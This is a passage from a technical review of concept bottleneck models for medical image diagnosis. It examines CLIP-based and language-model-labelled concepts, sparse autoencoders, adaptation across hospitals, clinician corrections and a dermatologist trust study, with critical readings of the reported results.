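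In the third step, let p be CLIP's scores for one phrase across the training images and q the new layer's values for the same images, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises

similarity = Σ q³p³ / (‖q³‖ × ‖p³‖)

Cubing gives extreme scores most of the influence. A score of 2 becomes 8, while 0.5 becomes 0.125. The concept value therefore has to agree with CLIP mainly on images that fit the phrase unusually well or badly. The last filter removes concepts with a similarity below 0.45 on validation images.

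The method worked well on everyday photographs, but none of the five datasets was medical. On the CUB bird images it reached 74.3% accuracy without using the crowd workers' labels, compared with 76.7% for the standard network. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 4,505 concepts, it reached 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A full run took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor.

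The last filter compares each concept value with CLIP's score, and no step compares it with what a person would see in the image. A concept can therefore pass even when CLIP is wrong. If CLIP gave bright mammograms a high score for "spiculated margin", the new layer would learn to detect brightness and the filter would keep the concept.

### Why it fails on medical images

Concept lists written by language models can include things that no image shows. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found phrases such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report" in automatically written vocabularies for skin lesions. In one example, a label-free CBM misclassified a melanoma as a vascular lesion, mainly because it detected no "dryness or scaling" and no "hair follicles". Another model with an automatically written vocabulary classified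 the melanoma correctly, but its leading concept was "cancer", which does not explain the diagnosis.

The prompts can also invite misleading cues. If a prompt asks what is commonly seen around a collapsed lung, "chest drain" is a sensible answer, but a drain is a sign that somebody has already treated the patient. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, report that prompting a GPT model directly often produced redundant or noisy concepts, which made the list longer and the predictions worse.

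The larger problem is that CLIP may not recognise even a good medical phrase. Harmanani and colleagues compared the label-free design with a CBM trained on human concept labels and with a standard CLIP image encoder. The table gives the AUC for detecting breast cancer.

| Model | Ultrasound | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP encoder | 0.935 | 0.824 |
| CBM with a CLIP encoder and human concept labels | 0.918 | 0.818 |
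| Label-free CBM | 0.600 | 0.700 |

Giving up human labels reduced the label-free design's performance only slightly on bird images, but on ultrasound the model lost most of its ability to find cancer. The machine-written list of concepts is probably not the main reason. Harmanani and colleagues also tried the method with a curated list and reported whichever version did best, so the curated list cannot have raised the ultrasound AUC above 0.600.

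They also found that CLIP was weak on cues specific to one type of scan, even after training on the breast images. Posterior shadowing, for example, is a dark band behind a mass that blocks sound, and it exists only in ultrasound. They attribute this weakness to the photographs CLIP originally learned from, which rarely show such effects of scanner physics. That fits the near-chance concept scores that Ma and Gilhuijs recorded for VLMs on breast and lung findings.

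### A dermatology model trained on captions

If CLIP fails because it was trained on too few medical images, training on captioned medical images should help. Kim and colleagues published MONET, a VLM for dermatology, in 2024. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, they trained it on 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed and textbooks. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that dermatologists verified that MONET labels skin concepts accurately, and that it outperformed supervised models built on earlier labelled sets of clinical images.

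Nobody had to label those images for MONET, but their captions serve as expert labels because someone who understood each image chose it for an article or textbook and described it. Captions tend to mention whatever makes an image worth printing, so common and unremarkable findings may appear less often than they do in a clinic.

In an independent comparison, Patrício and colleagues used several VLMs to score the concepts in dermoscopic images, then trained a weighted sum of the scores to separate melanomas from moles. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives 50%.

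| Source of the concept values | PH2 | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM trained on the datasets' concept labels | 70.1% | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| CLIP (general) | 77.8% | 64.5% | 57.5% |
| BiomedCLIP (general biomedical) | 60.5% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| MONET (dermatology) | 84.1% | 73.1% | 56.0% |
| ExpLICD (dermatology) | 77.5% | 75.4% | 73.5% |

The PH2 results are weak evidence about medical concepts, because the dataset has only 200 images and even general CLIP beat the CBM on it. On the two larger datasets, MONET did worse than the CBM. It missed 80 of the 100 melanomas in the HAM10000 test set. Some of those misses may be due to the weighted sum, which may have been biased towards "mole" because only 28% of its training images were melanomas. BiomedCLIP was trained on biomedical articles in general and classified every HAM10000 lesion as harmless, so medical text alone is not enough,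 and the text probably has to describe the kind of image being classified.

### Replacing the diagnostic rule as well

Patrício and colleagues later replaced the weighted sum with a language model. Their method has two steps. First, a VLM scores each concept, and a threshold marks it as present or absent. A language model then receives these results as text and classifies the lesion as melanoma or mole. The rule linking concepts to diagnosis therefore comes from what the language model learned about melanoma during training. A doctor can correct a concept by editing the text, and adding a new concept requires no retraining. The threshold also removes the fractional values through which a CBM can leak information.

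When the concepts came from CLIP, the results depended almost entirely on which language model was used. On HAM10000, one language model classified 98% of the moles as melanoma, while another missed 89% of the melanomas. CLIP's concepts evidently contained so little information that each language model defaulted to a particular diagnosis.

The method did much better with ExpLICD, a VLM trained on dermoscopic images and written diagnostic criteria. The reported relative improvements over the CBM were 21% on PH2, 3% on Derm7pt and 6% on HAM10000, with a few solved examples added to the prompt where these helped. The gain on Derm7pt is doubtful because the CBM's sensitivity of 69.3% and specificity of 89.5% in the preprint average 79.4%, but the paper lists its balanced accuracy as 77.6%. A 3% improvement on the listed figure gives 79.9%, only 0.5 percentage points above the recalculated one.

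The paper describes the method as requiring no training, which is true only for the hospital that adopts it. ExpLICD had already been trained on skin images, using a concept list from language models or medical experts. Replacing MONET's predicted concepts with the recorded expert labels also significantly raised balanced accuracy on all three datasets, so the language models could use good concepts, but MONET was not supplying them.

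### Concepts from medical documents, tested in changed hospitals

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) presents KnoBo, a CBM for chest X-rays and skin lesions. A search program retrieves passages about each disease from 5.5 million PubMed articles, and GPT-4 turns them into concepts phrased as questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy patch in the lung). These questions then serve as search terms for more passages, and the process repeats until the list has 150 concepts. Each concept is linked to its source passage, which a doctor can look up.

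KnoBo takes its concept labels from text about each image rather than from CLIP's scores. For X-rays, a language model classified whether each radiology report in MIMIC-CXR implied the concept. There were no reports for skin lesions, so GPT-4V, a general model that accepts images, wrote captions for 56,590 photographs. The researchers then trained a simple detector for each concept.

A language model also supplies part of the rule. For each pair of concept and diagnosis, it states whether the weight w should be positive (s = +1) or negative (s = −1), and training adds the average of

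|tanh(w) − s|

The tanh function maps the weight to a value between −1 and 1. If the weight should be positive, a weight of 1 adds 0.24 to the penalty and a weight of −1 adds 1.76.

Yang and colleagues built datasets with a misleading cue to test the model under changed conditions. In one, all the training images of one diagnosis came from Barcelona and all those of the other came from Vienna, and the pairing was reversed in the test images. In other datasets, the cue was sex, age, race, skin colour, body site or the patient's position. Every test had two equally common answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows average accuracy.

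| Model | X-rays, same pairing | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary split | Skin, same pairing | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Network trained on the concept data, without a bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

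In the test with Barcelona and Vienna, KnoBo scored 77.5% and the standard network 10.0%, probably because KnoBo learned to detect its concepts on other images, where they had no special connection with either city. The network without a bottleneck was nearly as robust on X-rays, so much of the benefit there came from this extra data. When the misleading cue was age, KnoBo scored 38.8%, which is worse than guessing and means that it still partly relied on the cue. Few real datasets have a cue that matches the diagnosis perfectly, so a hospital should expect a smaller drop in the standard network's performance than these tests produced.

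Yang and colleagues also changed one part of KnoBo at a time. They combined the misleading and ordinary tests into one overall score.

| Version | X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Full KnoBo | 73.7 | 78.2 |
| Vocabulary from GPT-4 without documents | 72.9 | 77.7 |
| Concept values from CLIP's scores | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Without the expected signs | 71.7 | 78.1 |

Removing the medical literature lowered performance by less than a point, presumably because GPT-4 had already learned much of it. Two medical students rated samples of 30 concepts and found those generated without the literature about as relevant as those from PubMed. Replacing the trained detectors with CLIP's scores lowered performance by four to five points, although the researchers had already adapted this CLIP model to medical images.

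For X-rays, the quality of the detectors comes from the radiologists who wrote the reports, as in XpertXAI. For skin lesions, no specialist described the photographs, and KnoBo scored six points below the standard network on the ordinary split. The researchers attribute this gap to the lack of large-scale data for learning the concepts. The students judged whether the concepts were relevant and could in principle be checked in an image, but not whether the detectors found them.

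### Models that follow the guideline and misread the scan

MedCBR, a system by Harmanani and colleagues, trains on breast images paired with reports. A VLM writes each report from the image, the expert's concept labels and a paraphrase of the BI-RADS clinical guideline. The trained model predicts concepts and a diagnosis, and a language model then uses these predictions and the guideline to write an explanation.

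MedCBR reached an AUC of 0.942 on ultrasound and 0.840 on mammograms. Adding the guideline-based reports raised AUC by less than 0.01 on each. The diagnosis is predicted directly from the image features, not from the concepts, so correcting a concept cannot change it. The explanation is post-hoc, and the language model is prompted to assume that the diagnosis is correct, so it will justify wrong diagnoses too.

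Experts contributed at almost every stage. A radiologist labelled 15 concepts in the main ultrasound dataset of 1,875 images. A radiologist also checked the VLM's reports, developed the scoring scheme and scored the explanations for 20 cases. The guideline is based on decades of reading mammograms and comparing them with pathology. Harmanani and colleagues list their approach's need for costly concept labels as a limitation.

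The researchers needed those labels to correct errors in the VLM's reports. When the VLM received only the image, its reports read well but were often inaccurate or inconsistent. Adding the guideline improved the structure and style but did not fully correct the errors, so the researchers added the expert's list of findings to the prompt.

They also had general and medical VLMs diagnose the images directly, with the guideline in the prompt. The table gives the ultrasound results. The last column shows how well the final BI-RADS category followed from the model's stated findings.

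| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Category follows the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 93.9% | 75.8% | not scored |
| MedCBR | 82.5% | 94.3% | 86% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 35.0% | 85.0% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 30.0% | 0.0% | 98% |

MedGemma and Qwen applied the guideline almost perfectly but missed about two-thirds of the cancers. This is possible because the scoring scheme measures whether a model interprets a finding correctly, not whether the finding is in the image. A model that invents a smooth margin and correctly concludes that smooth margins are benign gets full marks. Qwen's results are so far below chance that the researchers may have counted unusable answers as errors. MedGemma's pattern is plausible and more worrying, because its explanations would look competent to anyone who did not examine the scan.

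These were small models from 2025, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger and newer VLMs may do much better.

De Santis and colleagues tested a larger general model, GPT-4.1, as a labeller, but only on birds. It labelled 25 photographs at a time for each of 293 attributes in CUB. Its labels matched the crowd workers' labels 65.9% of the time when it was given only the attribute's name, and 69.5% when it was also given 25 example photographs. Labelling one photograph at a time raised agreement to 74.0% but needed 25 times as many requests. Noise in the crowd workers' labels limits how high agreement could go.

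GPT-4.1's training data surely included far more pictures of birds than of dermoscopic lesions, so birds should be easier for it to label. Yet in a related test, where the researchers had deliberately spoiled a fifth of the example photographs, it marked about 20% of absent attributes as present. At that rate, as with randomly flipped labels, most of the "present" labels for a rare finding would be false.

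### Finding concepts inside a trained network

All the methods so far choose the concepts first and then look for them in images. The network may be unable to detect those concepts, or may base its predictions on something else. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring patterns in the activations of a network that already performs the task.

The individual numbers in a layer are hard to interpret because each usually responds to several unrelated features. Suppose a layer has two numbers, which are (1, 1) for a lesion with a blue-white veil and (1, −1) for a lesion with hair lying across it. The first number is 1 in both cases, so it does not specifically represent the veil or the hair. Each feature is represented by a diagonal direction, which combines both numbers.

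A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions. It converts the layer's numbers a into a new list h, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild a from h. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

where â is the rebuilt version and the entries of h cannot be negative. The first term preserves the information, and the second makes each image use few entries. If every direction has length 1, the autoencoder can describe (1, 1) as 1.41 steps along one diagonal or as one step along each original axis. The diagonal costs 1.41 and the axes cost 2, so the penalty favours a single entry that is active for the veil.

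De Santis and colleagues used this in their Mechanistic CBM, published in March 2026. For skin lesions, they used a network that sorts dermoscopic images into seven diagnoses and represents each image as 2,048 numbers in the relevant layer. Their autoencoder converted these numbers into 512 entries, of which about 17 were active for each image. The network kept about 97% of its balanced accuracy when it ran on numbers rebuilt from these entries, so the entries captured most of the information it used.

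They then turned the entries into a CBM:

1. GPT-4.1 names each entry after receiving ten images in which it is highly active, with the relevant areas highlighted, and ten in which it is inactive.
2. Entries with almost identical names become one concept, which left 73 concepts for skin lesions.
3. GPT-4.1 labels each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. The researchers train a concept predictor on those labels and a weighted sum that predicts the diagnosis.

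De Santis and colleagues train a new predictor on labels for the names of the autoencoder's entries, although using the entries directly as concepts would be simpler. They regard a name as "only a hypothesis" about what an entry responds to, and training on labels for the name at least ties the concept value to the words the user will read.

On skin lesions, the Mechanistic CBM had a balanced accuracy of 70.1% when about five concepts accounted for 95% of each decision. At the same explanation length, the label-free CBM scored 64.3%, and the next-best concept-based model, which used concepts from a language model and labels from an object detector, scored 64.6%. The original network scored 75.4%. With longer explanations, averaged over settings from 5 to 30 concepts, the Mechanistic CBM scored 71.5% and the next-best model 70.8%. Concepts taken from the network therefore helped mainly when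 the explanation had to be short.

Naming and labelling the 73 concepts with this method cost about $12 at the prices given in the paper. A dermatologist would need about 40 hours to make the same 73,000 judgements at two seconds each.

### Who checks the names

Some of the concept names are terms dermatologists use. One melanoma prediction rested partly on "blue-white veil", a criterion on the seven-point checklist. One misdiagnosis rested on "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", a sign associated with basal cell carcinoma, and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. GPT-4.1, which named the concepts, presumably learned these terms from dermatologists' writing.

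GPT-4.1 named the concepts and labelled both the training and test images, and no dermatologist checked whether the names fit. The concept predictor's average AUC of 0.81 on skin lesions therefore measures agreement with GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 misidentified lamp glare as a blue-white veil in all three steps, the predictor would learn to detect glare and still score well. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that high scores show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable.

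They noticed a fault of this kind themselves. Several concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 gave too much weight to how the highlighting changed the surrounding skin.

The set of concepts found in a network also depends on the model that names them. Replacing GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open-source model, reduced the skin network's concepts from 73 to 38, because the names were more generic and more of them were merged. Balanced accuracy fell by only about one point, to 69.3%. A user would therefore get a noticeably different account of what the network detects, and the accuracy would be little help in deciding which account to believe.

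Accuracy is generally a poor test of whether concept names are meaningful. De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza" and had the models label images for them. When explanations used ten or more concepts, the Mechanistic CBM was about as accurate with these phrases as with real names, which they attribute to leakage. Real names improved accuracy only when explanations were limited to about three to five concepts. An older design, which labels a concept only on images of the classes it supposedly belongs to, nearly matched the original network's accuracy with one or two meaningless concepts per prediction.

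Automatic screening can catch some bad names. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar method that applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's features. A language model then scores each proposed concept on whether it is visible, distinguishes the classes and avoids shortcuts such as the background. This scoring could remove a concept named "ruler beside the lesion", but it would probably keep one named "irregular border" that actually responds to rulers, because the problem doesn't show in the name.

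### Where an expert's time still counts

Checking a sample takes far less time than labelling a dataset. For each of the 73 skin concepts, a dermatologist could examine 25 images labelled "present" and 25 labelled "absent". These 3,650 judgements would take about two hours at two seconds each, or ten hours at ten seconds each. If 20 of the 25 "present" labels for a concept were right, its true precision would probably lie between 61% and 91%. That estimate is too imprecise to certify the concept for use on patients, but estimates like it are enough to discard the worst concepts and identify which ones need proper labels.

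A hospital can reasonably compile a first vocabulary of concepts without an expert, because language models can supply the standard terms and someone can quickly delete those that an image can't show, such as "warm to the touch". For labelling images, the evidence favours replacing experts with models only where specialists have already described many similar images in reports or captions. In these studies, automatic labels for ultrasound features, mass margins and other fine distinctions were too unreliable to support an explanation. Better general models may produce more reliable labels, but confirming this will require images that experts have labelled independently.

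A language model that names features with terms from existing articles is also likely to give an unfamiliar feature a familiar name, and better image recognition may not fix this. De Santis and colleagues hope that concepts from inside a network could teach people something new, and they cite work in which chess grandmasters learned from concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. The network that predicted knee pain from X-rays better than the standard grade is a natural candidate in medicine. A sparse autoencoder might isolate the feature this network relies on, but the language model would probably call it "mild narrowing" or another familiar term. A radiologist would have to notice that the name does not fit and work out what the feature is.

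## How the need for expert concepts limits clinical use

A specialist's work on a concept-based model continues after training. Hospitals buy new scanners, see different patients and adopt revised reporting standards, and each change can affect what a concept means or how well the model detects it. Any diagnostic network needs some maintenance after such changes. The table separates the work common to all these networks from the work that concepts add.

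| Change | Work for any diagnostic network | Extra work for a concept-based model |
|---|---|---|
| New disease | Images with confirmed diagnoses | Terms for the disease's findings, and labels for them |
| New scanner or hospital | Local testing, and perhaps retraining on local diagnoses | Local concept labels, to check or retrain the concepts |
| Revised standard | New answers, if the diagnosis or grade has a new definition | New labels, if the findings have new definitions |
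| Monitoring after release | Comparison with later diagnoses | Expert readings of a sample of images |

### New patients and new terms

Even for a single disease, the right concepts can depend on the patient. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to tell melanomas from moles using established dermatological terms, some of which apply only to one part of the body. Parallel lines on the skin ridges are evidence of melanoma on the palms and soles, and pigment that invades the openings of hair follicles is evidence of it on the face. A clinic that sees many such lesions needs a model that uses these terms and is trained on enough labelled examples of them. According to Chanda and colleagues, earlier concept datasets had too few rare lesions and special body sites. They had 14 dermatologists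 annotate 3,611 images for their own dataset.

Requiring annotated images also limits how much data a model can learn from. In a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) report that the 2024 model generalised poorly because it could train only on annotated images. They added images that had only a diagnosis, and gave the network one output for the diagnosis and another for the characteristics. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images from the sources used in training and 76.9% on images from a clinic not used in training, compared with 83.6% and 77.1% for a standard network.

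Both networks did worse at the unfamiliar clinic, so concepts are unlikely to be the main cause of that drop. However, using the extra training data meant giving the diagnosis its own output, so the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the characteristics that the dermatologist sees. The network therefore resembles Koh and colleagues' multitask network more than a CBM.

### When a reporting standard changes

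How much work a revised standard creates depends on which part of it changes. TRACE, the brain tumour model by Tarek and colleagues, uses fixed formulas containing the RANO 2.0 thresholds, including a rule that a change in volume counts only if the tumour measured at least 0.5 cm³ on the first scan. If a later version lowered the threshold for progression from 40% growth to 35%, a programmer could change one number without anyone having to remeasure the tumours. The developers would still have to retrain the last step, and doctors would have to review any training cases whose official classification had changed.

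When a vocabulary changes, radiologists may have to relabel images. For example, the 2025 version of BI-RADS dropped the margin type "microlobulated". Software could convert the old labels if two margin types had been merged, but a label of "microlobulated" does not determine which of the remaining types a mass now has. In the Duke collection, this would affect only 41 of 1,136 masses, which a radiologist could relabel in about 40 minutes at one minute each. Splitting a common term in two would take far longer, because someone would have to look again at every image with that label.

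Coarser concepts are less sensitive to such revisions. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024) builds a CBM from the five BI-RADS properties of an ultrasound mass: shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern (how bright it looks inside) and posterior features (shadows or bright bands behind it). It reduces each property to a choice between benign-looking and suspicious. A margin is either circumscribed or not, so removing one of several terms for suspicious margins changes no labels unless radiologists now call some of those masses circumscribed. However, the model's output does not show whether a suspicious margin is spiculated or merely indistinct.

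### Moving to another hospital

Any kind of network can lose accuracy on unfamiliar equipment. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. The AUC fell by 0.05 on average when researchers tested models on scans from a different manufacturer or protocol.

Developers can fine-tune an ordinary network by training it a little further on local images with known diagnoses. Fine-tuning is riskier for a concept bottleneck model (CBM) because, if the local images have no concept labels, nothing in the extra training ensures that the concept values still measure the concepts they are named after.

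He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, adapt a CBM to a new site without further training or concept labels:

1. Before release, the developers record the average and standard deviation of each concept's value within each diagnostic class.
2. At the new site, the model predicts the concepts in a few images with known diagnoses.
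3. For each concept and class, the method combines the recorded average with the new values and calculates their standard deviation. If this is at least τ times the original standard deviation, the concept counts as confused for that class.
4. The method multiplies a concept by 0 if it is confused in more than half of the classes. It multiplies other confused concepts by 2 if they were usually present in the affected class at the original site.

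Suppose the concept "blue cytoplasm" averaged 0.8 in one type of white blood cell, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another laboratory's stain turns the cytoplasm pink, and the model scores four cells of this type at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Together with the recorded average of 0.8, these scores have a standard deviation of 0.24. The limit is the original standard deviation multiplied by τ, which He et al. set to 1.1 for blood cells. The concept counts as confused here because 0.24 exceeds the limit of 0.11. If it is confused in at least three of the five cell types, the model ignores it.

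With four images per class, the method needs only 8 labelled skin images or 20 labelled blood cells. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for the method and for fine-tuning on the same images, with eight per class for skin and four per class for blood cells.

| Network and task | New site: unchanged | Concepts adjusted | Fine-tuned | Original site: unchanged | Concepts adjusted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
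| VGG-16, skin | 58.7 | 60.8 | 56.6 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 57.1 |
| VGG-16, blood cells | 50.1 | 51.6 | 78.3 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| ResNet-34, blood cells | 27.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 61.0 |

On skin images, adjusting the concepts helped slightly, while fine-tuning lowered the score at both sites. On the blood cell images, fine-tuning improved the score at the new site far more than adjusting the concepts did. It sometimes made the model much worse at the original site, but this matters only if both sites must share one model, since a hospital can fine-tune its own copy without changing anyone else's.

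A better reason to avoid fine-tuning is that it may make correcting the concepts less useful. One of the paper's three reviewers recommended rejection because of the weak blood cell results, and argued that fine-tuning would keep the model interpretable and open to correction. But in their published reply, He and colleagues report that on skin images, correcting concepts improved the other versions of the model but did little for the fine-tuned ones or made them worse. They give no figures. If this result holds, a hospital that fine-tunes on diagnoses alone may get a more accurate model whose concepts a doctor can no longer usefully correct.

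The adjustment does not correct the concepts either. It makes "blue cytoplasm" count as absent in every cell, and it can produce values that are not probabilities, since doubling 0.9 gives 1.8. A hospital would also have to choose τ, which was 1.4 for skin and 1.1 for blood cells.

The surest remedy is still collecting expert labels at the new site, as the developers of the Moorfields retinal system did for scans from another manufacturer's device. Concepts can also make a model more robust from the start, as they did for KnoBo when its developers reversed a misleading cue.

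After a model is released, a hospital can compare its diagnoses with later biopsies, as it could for any model. Checking the concepts takes another expert reading, because a biopsy does not show whether a margin looked circumscribed on the scan. For common findings, this takes little time. A radiologist who reviewed 100 masses for five properties every three months would make 500 judgements, which take about 17 minutes at two seconds each. If the model were right about a property in 80 of the 100 masses, the margin of error for its accuracy would be about 8 percentage points. But a finding present in 5% of masses would appear only about five times, which is too few to measure how often the model misses it.

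### Correcting concepts takes a radiologist's time

Bunnell and colleagues present correction as a benefit of their ultrasound model. They developed it on 8,854 images from 994 women, of whom 249 had cancer. One radiologist with eight years' experience of breast ultrasound outlined the lesions and labelled their properties. A second radiologist read 900 images to measure agreement.

| Property | Kappa between the two radiologists | Model's AUC |
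|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Echo pattern | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Shape | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Orientation | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Posterior features | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The model performed worst on the property that the radiologists agreed on least. Both figures could be due to inconsistent labels or to the property being hard to see.

To estimate the benefit of corrections, the researchers used a program that compared the predicted properties with the first radiologist's labels and changed those that didn't match. They tried a minimal correction, which set the probability of the right answer to 0.51, and a maximal one, which set it to 0.99. The table shows the AUC for cancer with three versions of the diagnosis head.

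| Diagnosis head | No correction | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Small neural network | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Small neural network with one unnamed value | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

A standard network without concepts scored 0.850. The paper's abstract gives 0.876 as the starting point for corrections, but in the results, 0.876 is the standard network's score under a stricter rule for matching lesions.

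Entering the right answers with near certainty made every version worse. Bunnell and colleagues think this is because the head was trained on the model's own less certain predictions, so the near-certain values were unlike its training inputs. Suppose a margin is suspicious, but the model gives that only a 30% probability. If the head works with log-odds, the minimal correction raises its input by 0.9 and the maximal one raises it by 5.4.

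A radiologist who clicks on "not circumscribed" does not mean that the chance is 51%, so the screen's designers must decide how far the click moves the value. A poor choice can make the diagnosis less accurate even when the correction is right. With the unnamed value included, even minimal corrections had no effect on the AUC. Bunnell and colleagues suggest that the head relied on that value and did not use the named properties, as Koh and colleagues had feared.

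No clinician corrected the model in these results, although Tarek and colleagues describe them as clinician intervention. The program used labels from the radiologist who had labelled the training images. Another radiologist would sometimes enter different labels, particularly for posterior features.

Real corrections would also take time. The test set has 872 outlined areas from 200 women, or about four each, because a lesion can appear in several images. Checking five properties in each area requires about 22 judgements per woman. At two seconds per judgement, that is about 36 minutes for 50 women. The paper recommends the model for places where one radiologist may serve a large population, and time for these checks would be especially scarce there.

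Delegating the corrections is difficult because anyone who can reliably judge these properties can usually read the whole image. Correcting the model is therefore worthwhile only if checking its findings is faster than diagnosing without it, or if the corrected diagnosis is better than the radiologist's own. Bunnell and colleagues did not measure either of these in their experiment.

### Asking about fewer findings

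A model could save time by asking only about the findings that matter for the patient at hand. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a method called CooP that gives each unchecked concept a score and asks about the highest:

score = α × uncertainty + β × expected change in the prediction − γ × cost

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the developers choose the weights α, β and γ on validation images. Suppose all three weights are 1. Pneumonia has an uncertainty of 0.9, an expected change of 0.5 and a cost of 1, so it scores 0.4. A fracture has an uncertainty of 0.4, an expected change of 0.3 and a cost of 0.1, so it scores 0.6. The question about the fracture comes first because someone whose time costs less can answer it, although the answer about pneumonia would probably be more useful.

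For chest X-rays, the researchers consulted domain experts and set the costs at 1 for very easy concepts, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. They suggest that a non-expert can recognise a fracture or a support device, while recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician and some findings require a radiologist. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it does not reduce the need for a radiologist when the diagnosis depends on the difficult findings.

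The method outperformed a fixed order of questions on chest X-rays, knee X-rays and bird images. The size of the gain is unclear, because the abstract gives 5–10% after five questions and the results section gives 20–25%, for slightly different comparisons. A program answered all the questions, and the researchers did no experiments with people.

For one bird photograph, CooP selected two concepts for labelling, the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were folded. The program could supply these labels because they came from a majority vote over the whole species. A person looking at the photograph might not have been able to tell. On a scan, too, the model may be most uncertain about a finding because the image does not show it clearly, and a radiologist would then have to guess or order another scan.

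Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead fix one order for all images, so that a user can start at the top and stop early. At each step, they choose the concept c with the highest value of

I(c; y) − average of I(c; each concept already chosen)

where I is mutual information and y is the class. The first term favours informative concepts, and the second avoids near-duplicates such as "red breast" and "red chest". They then train one network with several diagnosis heads, which use the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on.

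On the CUB birds, the head with 32 concepts identified species with 71.8% accuracy, close to the 73.2% for the head with all 112. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when a program corrected the first 16 concepts, and to 98.5% with 32 corrections. On a dataset with 256 attributes, however, corrections began to help only after about 125 of them. In a third test, predicting whether people had labelled a face as attractive, accuracy was almost perfect after three corrections. That dataset has 40 attributes, including attractiveness, and the paper reports using 40 concepts, so the concepts may have included the answer.

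Chen and colleagues argue that the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, K. Their theorem requires the chance of having to check a further level to shrink as fast as the levels grow. If each level doubles the number of concepts, the chance must halve each time. On the birds, they report that it shrinks by a factor of only 0.9636 per level. Taken at face value, their formula then gives

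expected checks ∝ K^(1 + log₂ 0.9636) ≈ K^0.95

which is almost proportional to the number of concepts. The ordering clearly helps on the birds, but this measurement does not support the logarithmic claim.

None of these images were medical. A fixed order could also put a rare finding near the end because it carries little information about the average patient, even if it determines the diagnosis for the few who have it. Bogani and colleagues let people make real corrections to concepts, but those people were members of the public judging emails and sparrows.

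### What concept explanations did for dermatologists

Reading an explanation is less demanding for a doctor than correcting one. The model by Chanda and colleagues predicts melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma characteristics. It names these characteristics and marks where it found them. In their 2024 study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and moles in three phases, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation.

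| Support | Clinicians' balanced accuracy | Agreement with the model | Agreement when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Diagnosis | 72.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 79.5% | 67.9% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the diagnosis. Adding the explanations raised it by a further 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Yet the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% on average and their trust in the model by 18%. Every participant saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of these changes.

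More trust is useful only if it helps clinicians tell good advice from bad. Agreement rose by a similar or larger amount when the model was wrong, although this increase could be due to chance (4.8 percentage points, confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). Clinicians also trusted predictions marked as uncertain just as much as those marked as confident. The study gives some reason to investigate whether explanations cause over-reliance, but does not establish that they do.

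Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy gained more from explanations than from the diagnosis alone. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they saw explanations. This fits the concern that a named finding mainly helps people who can check it.

The clinicians often disagreed about which characteristics a lesion showed. Chanda and colleagues compared the characteristics that two clinicians chose for the same lesion using a score that divides twice the number of shared choices by the total number of choices. If one clinician chooses three characteristics and another chooses four, with one in common, the score is 2/7, or 0.29. The score averaged 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between clinicians and the model. The model's explanations therefore matched a clinician's about as well as another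 clinician's did, but a doctor can expect to disagree with many of them.

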